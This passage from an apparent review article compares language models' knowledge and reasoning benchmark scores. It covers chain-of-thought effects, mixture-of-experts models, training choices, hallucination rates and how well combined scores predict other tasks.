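| Success per step | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 61% |

If recalling a fact is a single step, these two models will be 4 points apart on a knowledge test and 30 points apart on a test of ten-step problems. Shrinking a model so that it becomes slightly less reliable may therefore barely change its knowledge score but lower its reasoning score a lot.

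The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions don't fit real problems very well, partly because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model gets every step right on half the problems and 90% of the steps right on the other half. Its average is still 95% per step, but it will solve 67% of the ten-step problems rather than 60%, because its errors are concentrated in the hard half.

A model may also check its work. If it catches and fixes half its mistakes without introducing new ones, its success rate rises from 95% to 97.5% per step and from 60% to 78% over ten steps. Lin and Huang report that larger models check their work more and use the conditions stated in a problem to rule out wrong approaches. But they looked only at questions where the larger model did much better, and used another model to explain why the larger one had succeeded. That method can suggest what larger models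 do well, but it can't measure how much checking contributed to their scores.

Checking also makes some right answers wrong, especially in small models. In Yang and colleagues' MMLU comparison, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters corrected 29% of its wrong answers but changed 53% of its right answers to wrong ones. The 70-billion-parameter version corrected 38% and made only 7% of its right answers wrong. These rates are for whole answers, not single steps, but they suggest that a small model may gain little from checking. The formula may therefore describe small models better than large ones.

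### What thinking before answering can and can't do

A standard model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token it writes, however hard the question is. If it answers immediately, it has to fit the whole derivation into the calculation for one or two tokens. Writing out the steps lets the model do more calculation, but can't supply a fact missing from its parameters.

A chain of thought should therefore raise reasoning scores more than knowledge scores. Wang and colleagues found this when they tested their 16 models with and without an instruction to reason first. Reasoning scores rose in 14 models, with a median change of 3.6 points (p = 0.008). Knowledge scores rose in 9, with a median change of 0.1 points (p = 0.597). One model, Gemma-7B, got worse at both. Sixteen models are too few to rule out a small effect on knowledge.

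Yang and colleagues got a similar result from two specialised tests. Reasoning before answering raised scores by 21 to 40 points on MathQA. On MedQA, a medical exam, the effect ranged from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 14.3.

Thinking can still help a model recall facts. Li compared 30 pairs of models with thinking switched on and off. Factual recall improved in 18 pairs, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. The benefit was greatest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure ones. We would expect this if thinking helps a model find facts it has stored but can't add new ones. On Ko and colleagues' Korean questions, thinking added between 0 and 3 points for the Qwen 3 models and slightly lowered the scores of both EXAONE models.

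Some of these changes come more from how often a model answers than from its memory. When Ko and colleagues translated their questions into English, the best Korean model declined to answer 45% of them and got 8.5% right. With thinking on, it declined fewer than 1% and got 15.3% right. Li attributes many of the losses in his comparison to the opposite effect, in which thinking made a model more cautious.

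### Does size help knowledge more?

Wang and colleagues found that knowledge scores rise more steadily with model size, which agrees with the extra gain Hardy and colleagues found for larger models on MMLU-Pro. But larger models also differ in training data and design, so Wang and colleagues describe the rise as a pattern, not as an effect of size alone.

The scores they publish for their example, Google's Gemma 3 models, are less clear-cut. From 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, the mean knowledge score rises by 14.5 points without a chain of thought and by 13 with one. The mean of the eight mathematics results in the reasoning score rises by 17 points without a chain of thought and by 10 with one. In this family, knowledge gains more from size than mathematics does only when the models use a chain of thought. Writing out the steps seems to make up for some of the smaller model's weakness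 in mathematics, but not for its missing facts.

Yang and colleagues make the stronger claim that size improves knowledge much more than reasoning. They measure knowledge by a model's accuracy when it answers immediately, and reasoning ability by the points it gains when it reasons first. From the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 32-billion-parameter one, immediate accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.9% to 79.5%, while the effect of reasoning changed only from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 1.5.

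This comparison is biased against reasoning, because better immediate answers leave less for reasoning to add. A model that gets 79.5% right immediately can gain at most 20.5 points. Immediate answers also aren't pure recall, as Wang and colleagues' probe suggested. The share of wrong answers that the Qwen models corrected is a fairer measure, and it rose only slightly, from 30% to 34%. But the questions that a larger model gets wrong are also harder, so correcting the same share of them may take more ability.

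### What developers choose to train on

Two models of the same size can have very different profiles of knowledge and reasoning scores, because developers choose what goes into the training text and what to reward in later training. For example, among 30 open models in Li's data, GPQA Diamond scores rose by about 2 points a month for models of a given size, or 24 points in a year. SimpleQA scores rose by only 0.03 points a month, and scores on Li's own factual questions rose by about 0.1, which was not distinguishable from zero.

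Newer models have therefore become much better at a test that requires reasoning, but they don't know more rare facts than older models of the same size. Some of the rise on GPQA may come from how developers run the test, since Li used the scores they published and more of the recent models write out their reasoning. We also can't tell from the comparison which changes in training were responsible, but synthetic textbooks, distillation and reinforcement learning are likely candidates.

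A synthetic textbook is training text that a larger model writes, usually with clear explanations and step-by-step worked examples. It repeats important facts many times but leaves out most of the trivia that a model would pick up from the web. We expect training on this text to raise reasoning scores and lower scores on obscure facts, though it might help with common ones.

Microsoft relied heavily on synthetic text to train its Phi models. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Phi 14B scored 84.1% on MMLU after reasoning, while a Qwen model of the same size scored 78.7%. Phi also corrected 47% of its initial mistakes, compared with Qwen's 37%. Its immediate answers scored 3 points higher too, so there is no sign that it had lost knowledge. But MMLU mainly tests the sort of facts that textbooks contain. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of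 synthetic text.

In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, often by training on its written solutions. A solution shows every step, so the small model can learn a method it might not have found on its own. It learns only the facts that happen to come up, and it has to fit them into fewer parameters. Distillation should therefore improve reasoning more than knowledge, but small models may not be able to use everything they are shown. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models benefited less than large ones from training on long chains of thought, and suggest that longer chains give a small model more chances to make a mistake.

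In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model tries a problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result with little computation. It teaches facts slowly, because marking an answer right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, while a founding year takes about nine bits to specify. The model also can't get a reward for a fact it never guesses.

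Alibaba trained QwQ 32B specifically for reasoning. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it followed the expected pattern, scoring 1.8 points lower than the ordinary Qwen 32B on MMLU when it answered immediately and 4.5 points higher after reasoning. It corrected 55% of its initial mistakes, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The improvement extended beyond subjects with checkable answers. In law, reasoning raised QwQ's score by 10.5 points and lowered the ordinary model's by 2.3. One pair of models can't establish that reinforcement learning always has these effects, but these two are more alike than Phi and Qwen are.

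Training choices can also raise knowledge scores. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the harm from junk text by putting a marker, such as a website's name, before the useful passages. The models learned which sources were rich in facts, and the loss of capacity fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The Korean model's lead over Llama probably also came from its training text, although its developers haven't published the exact mixture.

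### Models with many experts

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token goes through all the parameters, so adding parameters usually increases the calculation for each token. In some layers of a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), adding experts requires more memory but almost no extra calculation.

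If facts depend on storage and reasoning depends on calculation, adding experts should raise knowledge scores more than reasoning scores. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on biographies support the part about knowledge. A model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per parameter was just 1.3 times lower than a dense model's. It could therefore store almost nine times as many facts as a dense model with the same number of parameters in use (1/0.088 divided by 1.3).

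*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models of the same total size. The two kinds did equally well on tasks that depend on memory, but the dense models were better at reasoning. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that among models equally good at predicting text, those that did more calculation per token reasoned more accurately. Memorisation improved with total parameters, while reasoning was best at a particular ratio of training tokens to parameters. This fits Roberts and colleagues' finding that code needs more data.

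The newest evidence comes from models in actual use. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's study, total parameters explained 67% of the variance in factual recall, while the parameters used for each token explained 41%. The two effects are hard to separate because models with more total parameters also tend to use more per token, but the stronger link with total parameters agrees with the experiments.

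The evidence on reasoning is less consistent outside controlled experiments. GPT-OSS-20B uses fewer than 4 billion of its roughly 21 billion parameters for each token, yet it averaged 59.5% on Lin and Huang's reasoning benchmarks, almost the same as the dense Qwen3-8B, which uses all 8 billion. OpenAI and Alibaba trained these models differently, and training may have made up for GPT-OSS-20B using fewer parameters per token. A mixture-of-experts model can also compensate by writing a longer chain of thought, since each token takes less computation.

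## Which small models lead on knowledge but lag on reasoning, and which do the reverse?

Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B is ahead of a close rival on knowledge and commonsense and well behind it on mathematics. Its developers compared it with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B in *SmolLM2* (2025). These are the scores of the base versions, before any instruction tuning:

| Test | SmolLM2-1.7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
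| HellaSwag | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| ARC | 60.5 | 58.5 |
| PIQA | 77.6 | 76.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.6 | 34.1 |
| WinoGrande | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.2 | 40.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.4 | 13.7 |
| Natural Questions | 8.7 | 10.5 |
| TriviaQA | 36.7 | 20.9 |
| GSM8K | 31.1 | 61.7 |
| MATH | 11.6 | 34.3 |
| Mean of the first nine | 46.3 | 42.2 |
| Mean of all eleven | 41.8 | 43.2 |

SmolLM2 leads on eight of the first nine tests. Adding GSM8K cuts its lead in the average score to 0.7 points, and adding MATH as well puts Qwen ahead by 1.5 points. Correcting for guessing narrows Qwen's lead to 0.8 points.

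Earlier models show the same pattern. In *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Google's Gemma-2B beat Qwen2-1.5B by almost five points on both HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, but scored 17.7% on GSM8K, compared with 58.5% for Qwen2-1.5B.

### Could something other than ability explain the gap?

Answer format doesn't seem to fully explain the gap between knowledge and reasoning scores. Testers often use multiple choice for knowledge and written answers for multi-step reasoning, as in *Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (2026), but TriviaQA also requires a written answer, and SmolLM2 has its largest lead there.

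The size of that lead is less certain. SmolLM2's base version was ahead by 15.8 points in its developers' tests and by 9.4 in *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025). *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a lead of 7.6 points between the instruction-tuned versions.

The developers showed both models five worked examples for GSM8K, four for MATH and usually none for the other tests. Because both models got the same number of examples, that number is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

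Training data that resembled the tests probably helped SmolLM2. During the last trillion tokens of pretraining, 14% of its text was mathematical, including about 200 million tokens of problems adapted from GSM8K's training set. Its mean mathematics score rose from 7 to 22 in that stage, so the gap would probably have been wider without this text. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen2.5's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it also resembled the tests.

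The GSM8K gap between the instruction-tuned versions is 14.5 points, about half the gap between the untuned ones. On MATH, the tuned SmolLM2 leads by 21.0% to 19.6%, but Qwen's score looks wrong, because its untuned version scored 34.3%. When Ma and colleagues ran both tuned models on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, Qwen scored 53.0% and SmolLM2 17.6%.

SmolLM2 also loses its lead on MMLU-Pro after tuning, scoring 19.3% to Qwen's 24.2%. Qwen's base model scored 13.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and tuning is more likely to have taught it to handle ten-option questions than to have added that much knowledge. SmolLM2's advantage therefore seems real on trivia and commonsense, but not on academic knowledge.

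### Two newer cases

Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, tested about 30 small models with the same program, prompts and scoring. One of the base models was Trinity Nano, which Arcee AI released in December 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its roughly 6 billion parameters for each token, whereas Qwen3-8B uses all 8 billion of its parameters.

| Test | Trinity Nano | Qwen3-8B |
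|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70.1 | 64.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| PIQA | 81.9 | 80.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.1 | 55.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 42.8 |
| HellaSwag | 75.9 | 79.4 |
| WinoGrande | 66.1 | 68.4 |
| GSM8K | 55.7 | 83.2 |
| MATH-500 | 36.4 | 52.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 48.9 | 75.7 |
| Mean of the first eight | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| Mean of all eleven | 56.4 | 62.4 |

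The order changes again, but Trinity Nano's lead on the first eight tests is small. Adding MMLU, where Qwen scores 74.6% and Trinity Nano 63.8%, would put Qwen ahead even without the reasoning tests. The TriviaQA result is stronger evidence that Trinity Nano leads on knowledge, and it fits the evidence that mixture-of-experts models store many facts relative to the computation they use.

The other case is Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, from December 2025. In tests by Sassella and colleagues, it did better than any other open model on ITALIC, a set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions from Italian public examinations. The table compares it with two models that write long chains of thought. AIME is an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Its scores here are averages over eight attempts at each problem from 2024 and 2025.

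| Test | Ministral 3 8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 92.1 | 93.0 | 92.1 |
| MMLU | 78.6 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| ITALIC | 82.5 | 73.0 | 58.9 |
| GSM8K | 83.7 | 94.3 | 92.9 |
| AIME | 25.0 | 66.2 | 67.1 |
| Mean of the first three | 84.4 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Mean of all five | 72.4 | 82.0 | 79.7 |

Ministral falls from first place to last when the mathematics tests are included. (One ARC result for Ministral appears as 68.0% in the paper, but the standard error beside it and the published mean both imply about 92%.)

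Formatting explains part of this. Ministral's GSM8K score is the mean of a strict marking, which gave 75.1%, and a lenient one, which must have given about 92%. It therefore solved nearly as many of the easy problems as Qwen did. The AIME gap is probably much too large for formatting to explain. Ministral was the only one of the three not trained to reason at length before answering, which probably matters more.

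The ITALIC scores depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B scored 26.1% when instructed in a chat-style prompt to reply with only a letter, and 76.9% when instructed in a structured prompt to include reasoning. With each model's best ITALIC result, the means of the first three tests are 86.0 for Ministral, 85.5 for GPT-OSS-20B and 84.6 for Qwen. Ministral still leads, but by too little to show that it knows more in general.

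### Knowing one country well

Ministral's advantage was in knowledge of Italy and Italian, and several other small models lead only on knowledge of one language or country. The Italian model Velvet-14B beat the 16-billion-parameter EngGPT2, also Italian, by 68.1% to 59.3% on ITALIC when both had to answer with a letter. But EngGPT2 scored higher on ARC and MMLU, so its mean was higher both without the mathematics tests (71.4 to 64.5) and with them (67.6 to 50.9).

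Velvet-14B and five other models scored zero on AIME. Sassella and colleagues read the failed answers to check whether the marking was at fault. Some models had left out the required answer box, but the vast majority of those answers were also wrong.

In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024) give a reason local models might have this profile. They tested 35 base models on 19 Japanese and English benchmarks. Scores on GSM8K and its Japanese translation had a correlation of 0.94, so a model that learned arithmetic from English text could also use it in Japanese. But scores on NIILC, a quiz that includes questions about Japanese history and society, correlated negatively with scores on most of the English tests.

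A developer with a limited budget who trains mainly on Japanese text will therefore gain local facts that rarely appear in English text, but may fall behind on mathematics. This happened with the Japanese models trained from scratch, which were competitive on most Japanese tests despite their small size, except in arithmetic and programming.

### Gaps that are probably testing faults

Some apparent cases depend on one doubtful score. In Ma and colleagues' tests, MiniCPM 2B averaged 58.7 on eleven tests of commonsense, science, reading and knowledge, just above SmolLM2's 58.5. With GSM8K and MATH-500 included, MiniCPM's average fell to 51.2 and SmolLM2's to 54.3. But MiniCPM scored only 4.4% on GSM8K, which has grade-school problems. It should have scored higher, since it got 14.8% on the much harder competition problems in MATH-500. Without GSM8K, both models average 55.1.

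An arithmetic error in the same table changes MiniCPM's rank. Ma and colleagues give it an overall average of 42.05, the lowest of six models, but its 16 published scores average 47.04, which puts it fourth. The averages for BitNet's other four rivals are also too low, by 0.2 to 1.9 points, while BitNet's is correct. The overall average also combines percentages with scores out of 10 from MT-Bench, a conversation test. Doubling an MT-Bench score from 3 to 6 would therefore raise a model's average by less than 0.2 points.

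In Vollmer's tests, Falcon-H1 7B beat Qwen3-8B on PIQA, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, but scored 48.3% on GSM8K compared with Qwen's 83.2%. At first, it seems to be an example of a model with a different architecture that also leads on knowledge but lags on reasoning. It combines ordinary attention with state-space layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token.

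However, it was slightly ahead of Qwen on both MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. It also scored higher on translated GSM8K problems (59.6%) than on the English originals, on which the 3-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 scored 69.0%. The most likely explanation is that the marking program misread the larger model's English answers, so its low English score is poor evidence that state-space models reason badly.

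Knowledge scores can be suspect too. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* reports that the older Falcon3-7B scored only 11.1% on TriviaQA, compared with 50.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and that Falcon3-1B scored below a SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters. The Falcon3 scores may be low because the training text lacked trivia or because the models' answers didn't match the expected wording, but the scores alone don't show which.

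### Models that reason well and know little

Microsoft's phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, is a familiar example of the reverse profile, strong reasoning with weak knowledge. Its technical report gives it 80.4% on MATH and 3.0 on SimpleQA, compared with 44.6% and 7.6 for Phi-3, its predecessor of the same size. SimpleQA is deliberately difficult. Ko and colleagues explain that its question writers had to replace any question that four OpenAI models consistently answered correctly.

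Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T (Ma and colleagues) has a milder version of this profile. Each of its roughly 2 billion weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, so a weight can hold at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits. Ordinary models stored 2 bits per weight in experiments with invented biographies. BitNet had the highest GSM8K score of the six models, 58.4%, and the second-lowest TriviaQA score, 33.6%. SmolLM2 had the opposite profile, scoring 45.1% on GSM8K and 46.0% on TriviaQA. The storage limit may have contributed to BitNet's profile, but Ma and colleagues also added synthetic mathematics problems to its training text.

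GPT-OSS-20B is a stronger example. It scored 67.1% on AIME in Sassella and colleagues' tests but 6.7% on SimpleQA, according to OpenAI's model card. The ITALIC results show that the prompt can cause a low knowledge score for this model, but SimpleQA has no answer letters to choose from, so that problem can't explain the result.

Vollmer alone built a 2026 successor, Metis-1.6 Logos, which has 10.2 billion parameters and runs every token through its layers twice. Its scores appear below with those of two other instruction-tuned models from the same tests. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by students at Harvard and MIT.

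| Test | Logos | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.0 | 81.4 | 77.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.1 | 68.9 | 59.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 3.8 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| MATH-500 | 89.4 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.5 | 52.1 | 16.7 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 63.6 | 41.7 | 12.1 |
| Mean of the first three | 43.6 | 52.2 | 47.1 |
| Mean of all six | 58.6 | 56.4 | 41.4 |

Logos ranks last on the three knowledge tests but first overall. Across eleven mathematics benchmarks, it ranks second of 30 models, behind Gemma 4 12B.

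Vollmer's results also show that Logos's reasoning and knowledge scores diverged during post-training. Its MATH-500 score rose from 26.6% to 89.4%, while its SimpleQA Verified score rose only from 3.4% to 3.8%. The test conditions differed, since the finished model could generate reasoning before answering, but 200 billion tokens of fine-tuning evidently added a great deal of mathematics and hardly any rare facts. Logos was also trained on only about 1 trillion tokens in total, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3-8B, so it was exposed to far fewer facts.

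Leaked problems could account for part of Logos's lead on AIME and HMMT. Vollmer removed from the training data text that overlapped with benchmarks, but his list of benchmarks was older than the recent competitions, where Logos does best relative to its rivals. On MATH-500, its lead over Qwen3-8B is only 1.2 points.

The SimpleQA gaps in the table are also small. A score of 5% on 500 questions has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the difference between Logos and Granite could be sampling noise. MMLU is better evidence that Logos is weaker on knowledge.

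### Not knowing and not declining

When a model with a low SimpleQA score doesn't give the right answer, it may decline to answer or make something up. SimpleQA therefore sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. This table uses Ko and colleagues' results for Korean questions. Its last column gives the hallucination rate (incorrect answers as a share of all questions the model didn't get right).

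| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B | 31.6 | 6.1 | 62.3 | 91% |
| Kanana 1.5-8B | 27.7 | 1.2 | 71.0 | 98% |
| Kanana 1.5-2.1B | 14.6 | 9.3 | 76.1 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.3 | 0.7 | 94.0 | 99% |

Kanana 1.5-8B answers about five times as many questions correctly as Qwen3-8B, but when either model lacks the answer, it almost always guesses instead of declining. The smaller Kanana model answers about half as many correctly as the larger one and declines more often. Knowledge and the tendency to decline are evidently separate properties.

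Ko and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence typically differed from its actual accuracy by 90 points. Only about 5% of its attempted answers were right, so its average stated confidence must have been around 95.

SimpleQA's usual summary, the F-score, gives some credit for declining, though not much. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly, c, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, c/a, where a is the share attempted. This simplifies to:

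F = 2c / (1 + a)

A model that attempts every question and gets 5% right has an F-score of 5%. If it answered only the questions it knew, c and a would both be 0.05 and F would be 9.5%. It would no longer give wrong answers, but it would still score far below a model that knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest.

According to OpenAI's model card, GPT-OSS-20B answered 91.4% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly and declined only about 2%. Microsoft trained phi-4 to decline questions it was likely to get wrong, and reported that the finished model attempted far fewer SimpleQA questions than the base model. The finished model's SimpleQA score was also lower, although Microsoft considered its behaviour better.

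The same distinction applies to the largest models. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. At its highest effort setting, it guessed on 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions that it couldn't answer correctly. This hallucination rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, so the two results don't show that Astra reasons well but knows little.

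Astra's hallucination rate measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know, so it doesn't show how much Astra knows. For example, two models could each have a rate of 59% on 100 questions. If one knows 60 of the answers, it will give about 24 wrong answers and decline 16 times. If the other knows only 20, it will give about 47 wrong answers and decline 33 times. The rate has little effect on Astra's rank because it determines only 5% of the index. Declining instead of guessing every time would add about 3 points.

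### Which profile is more common now?

Small instruction-tuned models now seem more likely to be strong at mathematics and weak at factual recall than the reverse. Vollmer's main comparison of Logos with models of similar size gives AIME 2025 and SimpleQA Verified scores for eleven models, including Logos. Six solved more than half the AIME problems, but none of those six answered more than 7% of the factual questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly.

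Those percentages can't be compared directly, because SimpleQA Verified consists of questions that are hard for models, so the order of the models is more informative. The rank correlation between the two tests is about zero across the eleven models, which means AIME scores are almost no help in predicting which of them will recall more facts. Liquid AI's LFM2.5-8B-A1B comes first on SimpleQA Verified, with 8.0%, and ninth on AIME, with 20.8%. The correlation is imprecise because there are only eleven models and their factual scores are so low, but the true figure is unlikely to be as high as those across large groups of models of very different strengths.

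The opposite profile, with stronger knowledge than reasoning, persists where developers haven't trained models to reason at length. SmolLM2 and Trinity Nano showed it as base models, and Ministral 3 8B showed it as an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Single-language models often do too. Nobody appears to have counted small models by profile, so this judgement rests on a few comparison tables, which tend to include the popular reasoning models.

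### What search tools change

Web search can make up for a model's lack of factual knowledge. In March 2025, OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that search the web, and reported SimpleQA scores of 90% and 88%. Without search, GPT-4o scored just under 40% and GPT-4o mini about 10%. Search therefore reduced the gap between them from almost 30 points to 2. SimpleQA suits search particularly well, since each question has one short answer that its writers found in published sources. Facts that aren't on the web, or that depend on piecing together several pages, are harder to look up.

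A model that uses a search engine still has to reason from the text it gets back. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, tested this reasoning by giving models all the necessary documents. In each puzzle, the model had to infer a hidden string, such as a password, from invented documents. In the harder puzzles, one document might name a family member and another give the year of birth, and the model had to realise that the password combined them. The model had up to 50 guesses.

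The models, released in 2023 and 2024, were old by the time of the study. When the facts appeared together, LLaMA-3 8B solved 13 of 15 puzzles, but when they were scattered it solved only 5. LLaMA-2 13B went from 9 to 1. Steele and Katz then divided the work between three copies of the model, which extracted facts, proposed hypotheses and produced guesses, and learned from failed attempts. They also measured separately how many of the relevant facts three of the models found:

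| Model | Relevant facts found | Scattered puzzles solved | Expected if the model combined facts perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 92% | 80% | 79% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 89% | 53% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 82% | 20% | 55% |

Steele and Katz conclude that the difficulty lies in combining facts, because all three models found more than 80% of them. But a puzzle needs several facts, so small differences in how often models find each one add up. The last column shows the expected scores if equal numbers of puzzles need two, three or four facts and a model finds each fact independently. Compared with those scores, LLaMA-3 8B had no trouble combining what it found. LLaMA-2 13B solved 3 puzzles when about 8 would be expected, which is unlikely to be chance. With only 15 puzzles, Mixtral's shortfall could easily be chance.

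Dividing the work raised the number of puzzles solved from 5 to 12 for LLaMA-3 8B and from 1 to 3 for LLaMA-2 13B. The paper reports significant gains for LLaMA-3 (p < 0.001) and Mixtral (p = 0.014), but those p-values match a comparison with a simple pattern-matching program. Compared with the same model working alone, the p-values are about 0.025 for LLaMA-3 and 0.7 for Mixtral. This gives some evidence that a better procedure helps a model that can already reason, but little evidence that it makes up for an inability to reason.

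To use search, a model must also call the tool correctly, often several times, and find the useful sentence in a long page. Neither knowledge scores nor mathematics scores measure these skills. In Sassella and colleagues' tests, EngGPT2 completed only 1% of tasks that needed tool calls over several turns of conversation, and Velvet-14B completed none. Logos ranked fifth of 17 models on Vollmer's tool-calling test, but it scored 51.7% at retrieving information from texts of about 32,000 tokens, compared with 87.8% for Qwen3-8B. A model like Logos has the most to gain from looking facts up, but it would need short, well-chosen extracts.

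Looking things up helps a model that reasons badly only when the missing step is a fact, such as a formula. The model can find the rule for compound interest and still apply it to the wrong amount. A calculator or a program that runs code can do the arithmetic, but the model has to set up the problem first.

Finally, a model has to recognise when it needs to search. Qwen3-8B would seldom search if it relied on its own stated confidence, because it was about 95% confident in answers that were almost always wrong. Developers can avoid this problem by making the software search on every factual question, but this makes replies slower.

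## Does an average predict performance on other tasks, and does a profile do better?

Most people who look up a benchmark score want to know how well a model will do on tasks that no benchmark contains. The practical test of an average, or of a profile of separate scores, is therefore how well it predicts results that were not used to calculate it.

### Fitting old scores and predicting new ones

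Researchers usually measure the quality of such predictions with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the mean)

Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on a task. If we predicted 45, 50 and 55, the squared errors would add up to 50 and the squared differences from the mean to 200, so R² would be 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. Predicting the mean, 50, for every model would give an R² of 0. Predicting 60, 50 and 40 would give −3, because those predictions are worse than the mean.

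A high R² is easy to get if we choose the formula after seeing the results. With five models and five subscores for each, we can nearly always find five weights that reproduce the models' results on another task exactly, even if those results are random numbers. R² would be 1, but the weights would be useless for a sixth model. The share of variance that a first principal component explains also describes scores already in the data, so a large share doesn't guarantee good predictions. For a fair test, researchers hold back some results, fit the formula to the rest, and compare its predictions with the results they held back.

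How hard it is to predict a new model's score on a task depends on which scores are held out. Prediction is easiest when many similar models have already taken the task, harder when the new model is stronger than all of them, and hardest when no model has taken the task.

### Predicting how long a task a model can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

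Ho and colleagues tested whether the combined capability score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts this horizon. They fitted a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models, chosen at random. On the other 40%, R² was 0.85. The line corresponds to this formula, with the horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5, at 2.65.

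Individual benchmarks generally predicted the horizon less well. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench had negative R² values. The SWE-bench Verified result is surprising because many of METR's tasks also involve software. It may be due mainly to small samples or differences in how testers ran the models.

These figures favour combining benchmarks, but the samples are very small. Six of the 18 benchmarks did better than the combined score, including FrontierMath with 0.97, though none of the six had more than 13 models. The combined score was available for about twice as many, which would leave around ten models for the test. If we treat R² as a squared correlation, 0.85 from ten models is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.96, so the lead over GPQA Diamond could easily be chance. A more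 certain advantage of the combined score is that it can give a prediction for a model that hasn't taken a particular benchmark.

Newer models have both higher benchmark scores and longer horizons, so the two would correlate even if they were related only through release date. If two measures share only this trend, and the trend has twice the standard deviation of each measure's other variation, they will correlate at 0.8. That gives an R² of 0.64, about what the median benchmark achieved. Splitting the models at random doesn't remove this effect, because the test models come from the same period as those used to fit the line. A stricter test would fit the line to older models, predict newer ones, and check whether the combined score does better than release date alone.

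### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models on standard tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. Three principal components explained about 97% of the variance in these scores. The first, a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80%. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third emphasised mainly programming.

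They then predicted scores on other tasks with the formula:

score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three component scores, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's index. The weights β and the constant α differ from task to task. Ruan and colleagues usually fitted them to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, and tested the predictions on 30 models trained with more.

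The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Other researchers had called such abilities "emergent", meaning they seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain scale. The three components predicted the stronger models' scores much more accurately than training compute did, and Kearns notes that they also outperformed parameter counts.

Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024, and by September they had tested them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions held up well. This is stronger evidence than the original test because the researchers could no longer adjust the formulas to suit the results.

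The evidence on agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, is thinner. Ruan and colleagues used results from weaker models to predict the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one set of agent tasks, and of GPT-4 on another. The predictions were accurate, but there were only three. For both sets, the fitted weight on programming was large, so an equal-weight average of the same tests would not have been the best guide to how well a model works as an agent.

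Fitting the weights requires many other models' scores on the same task, so the method can predict a new model's score on an established task but not any model's score on a task that nobody has run.

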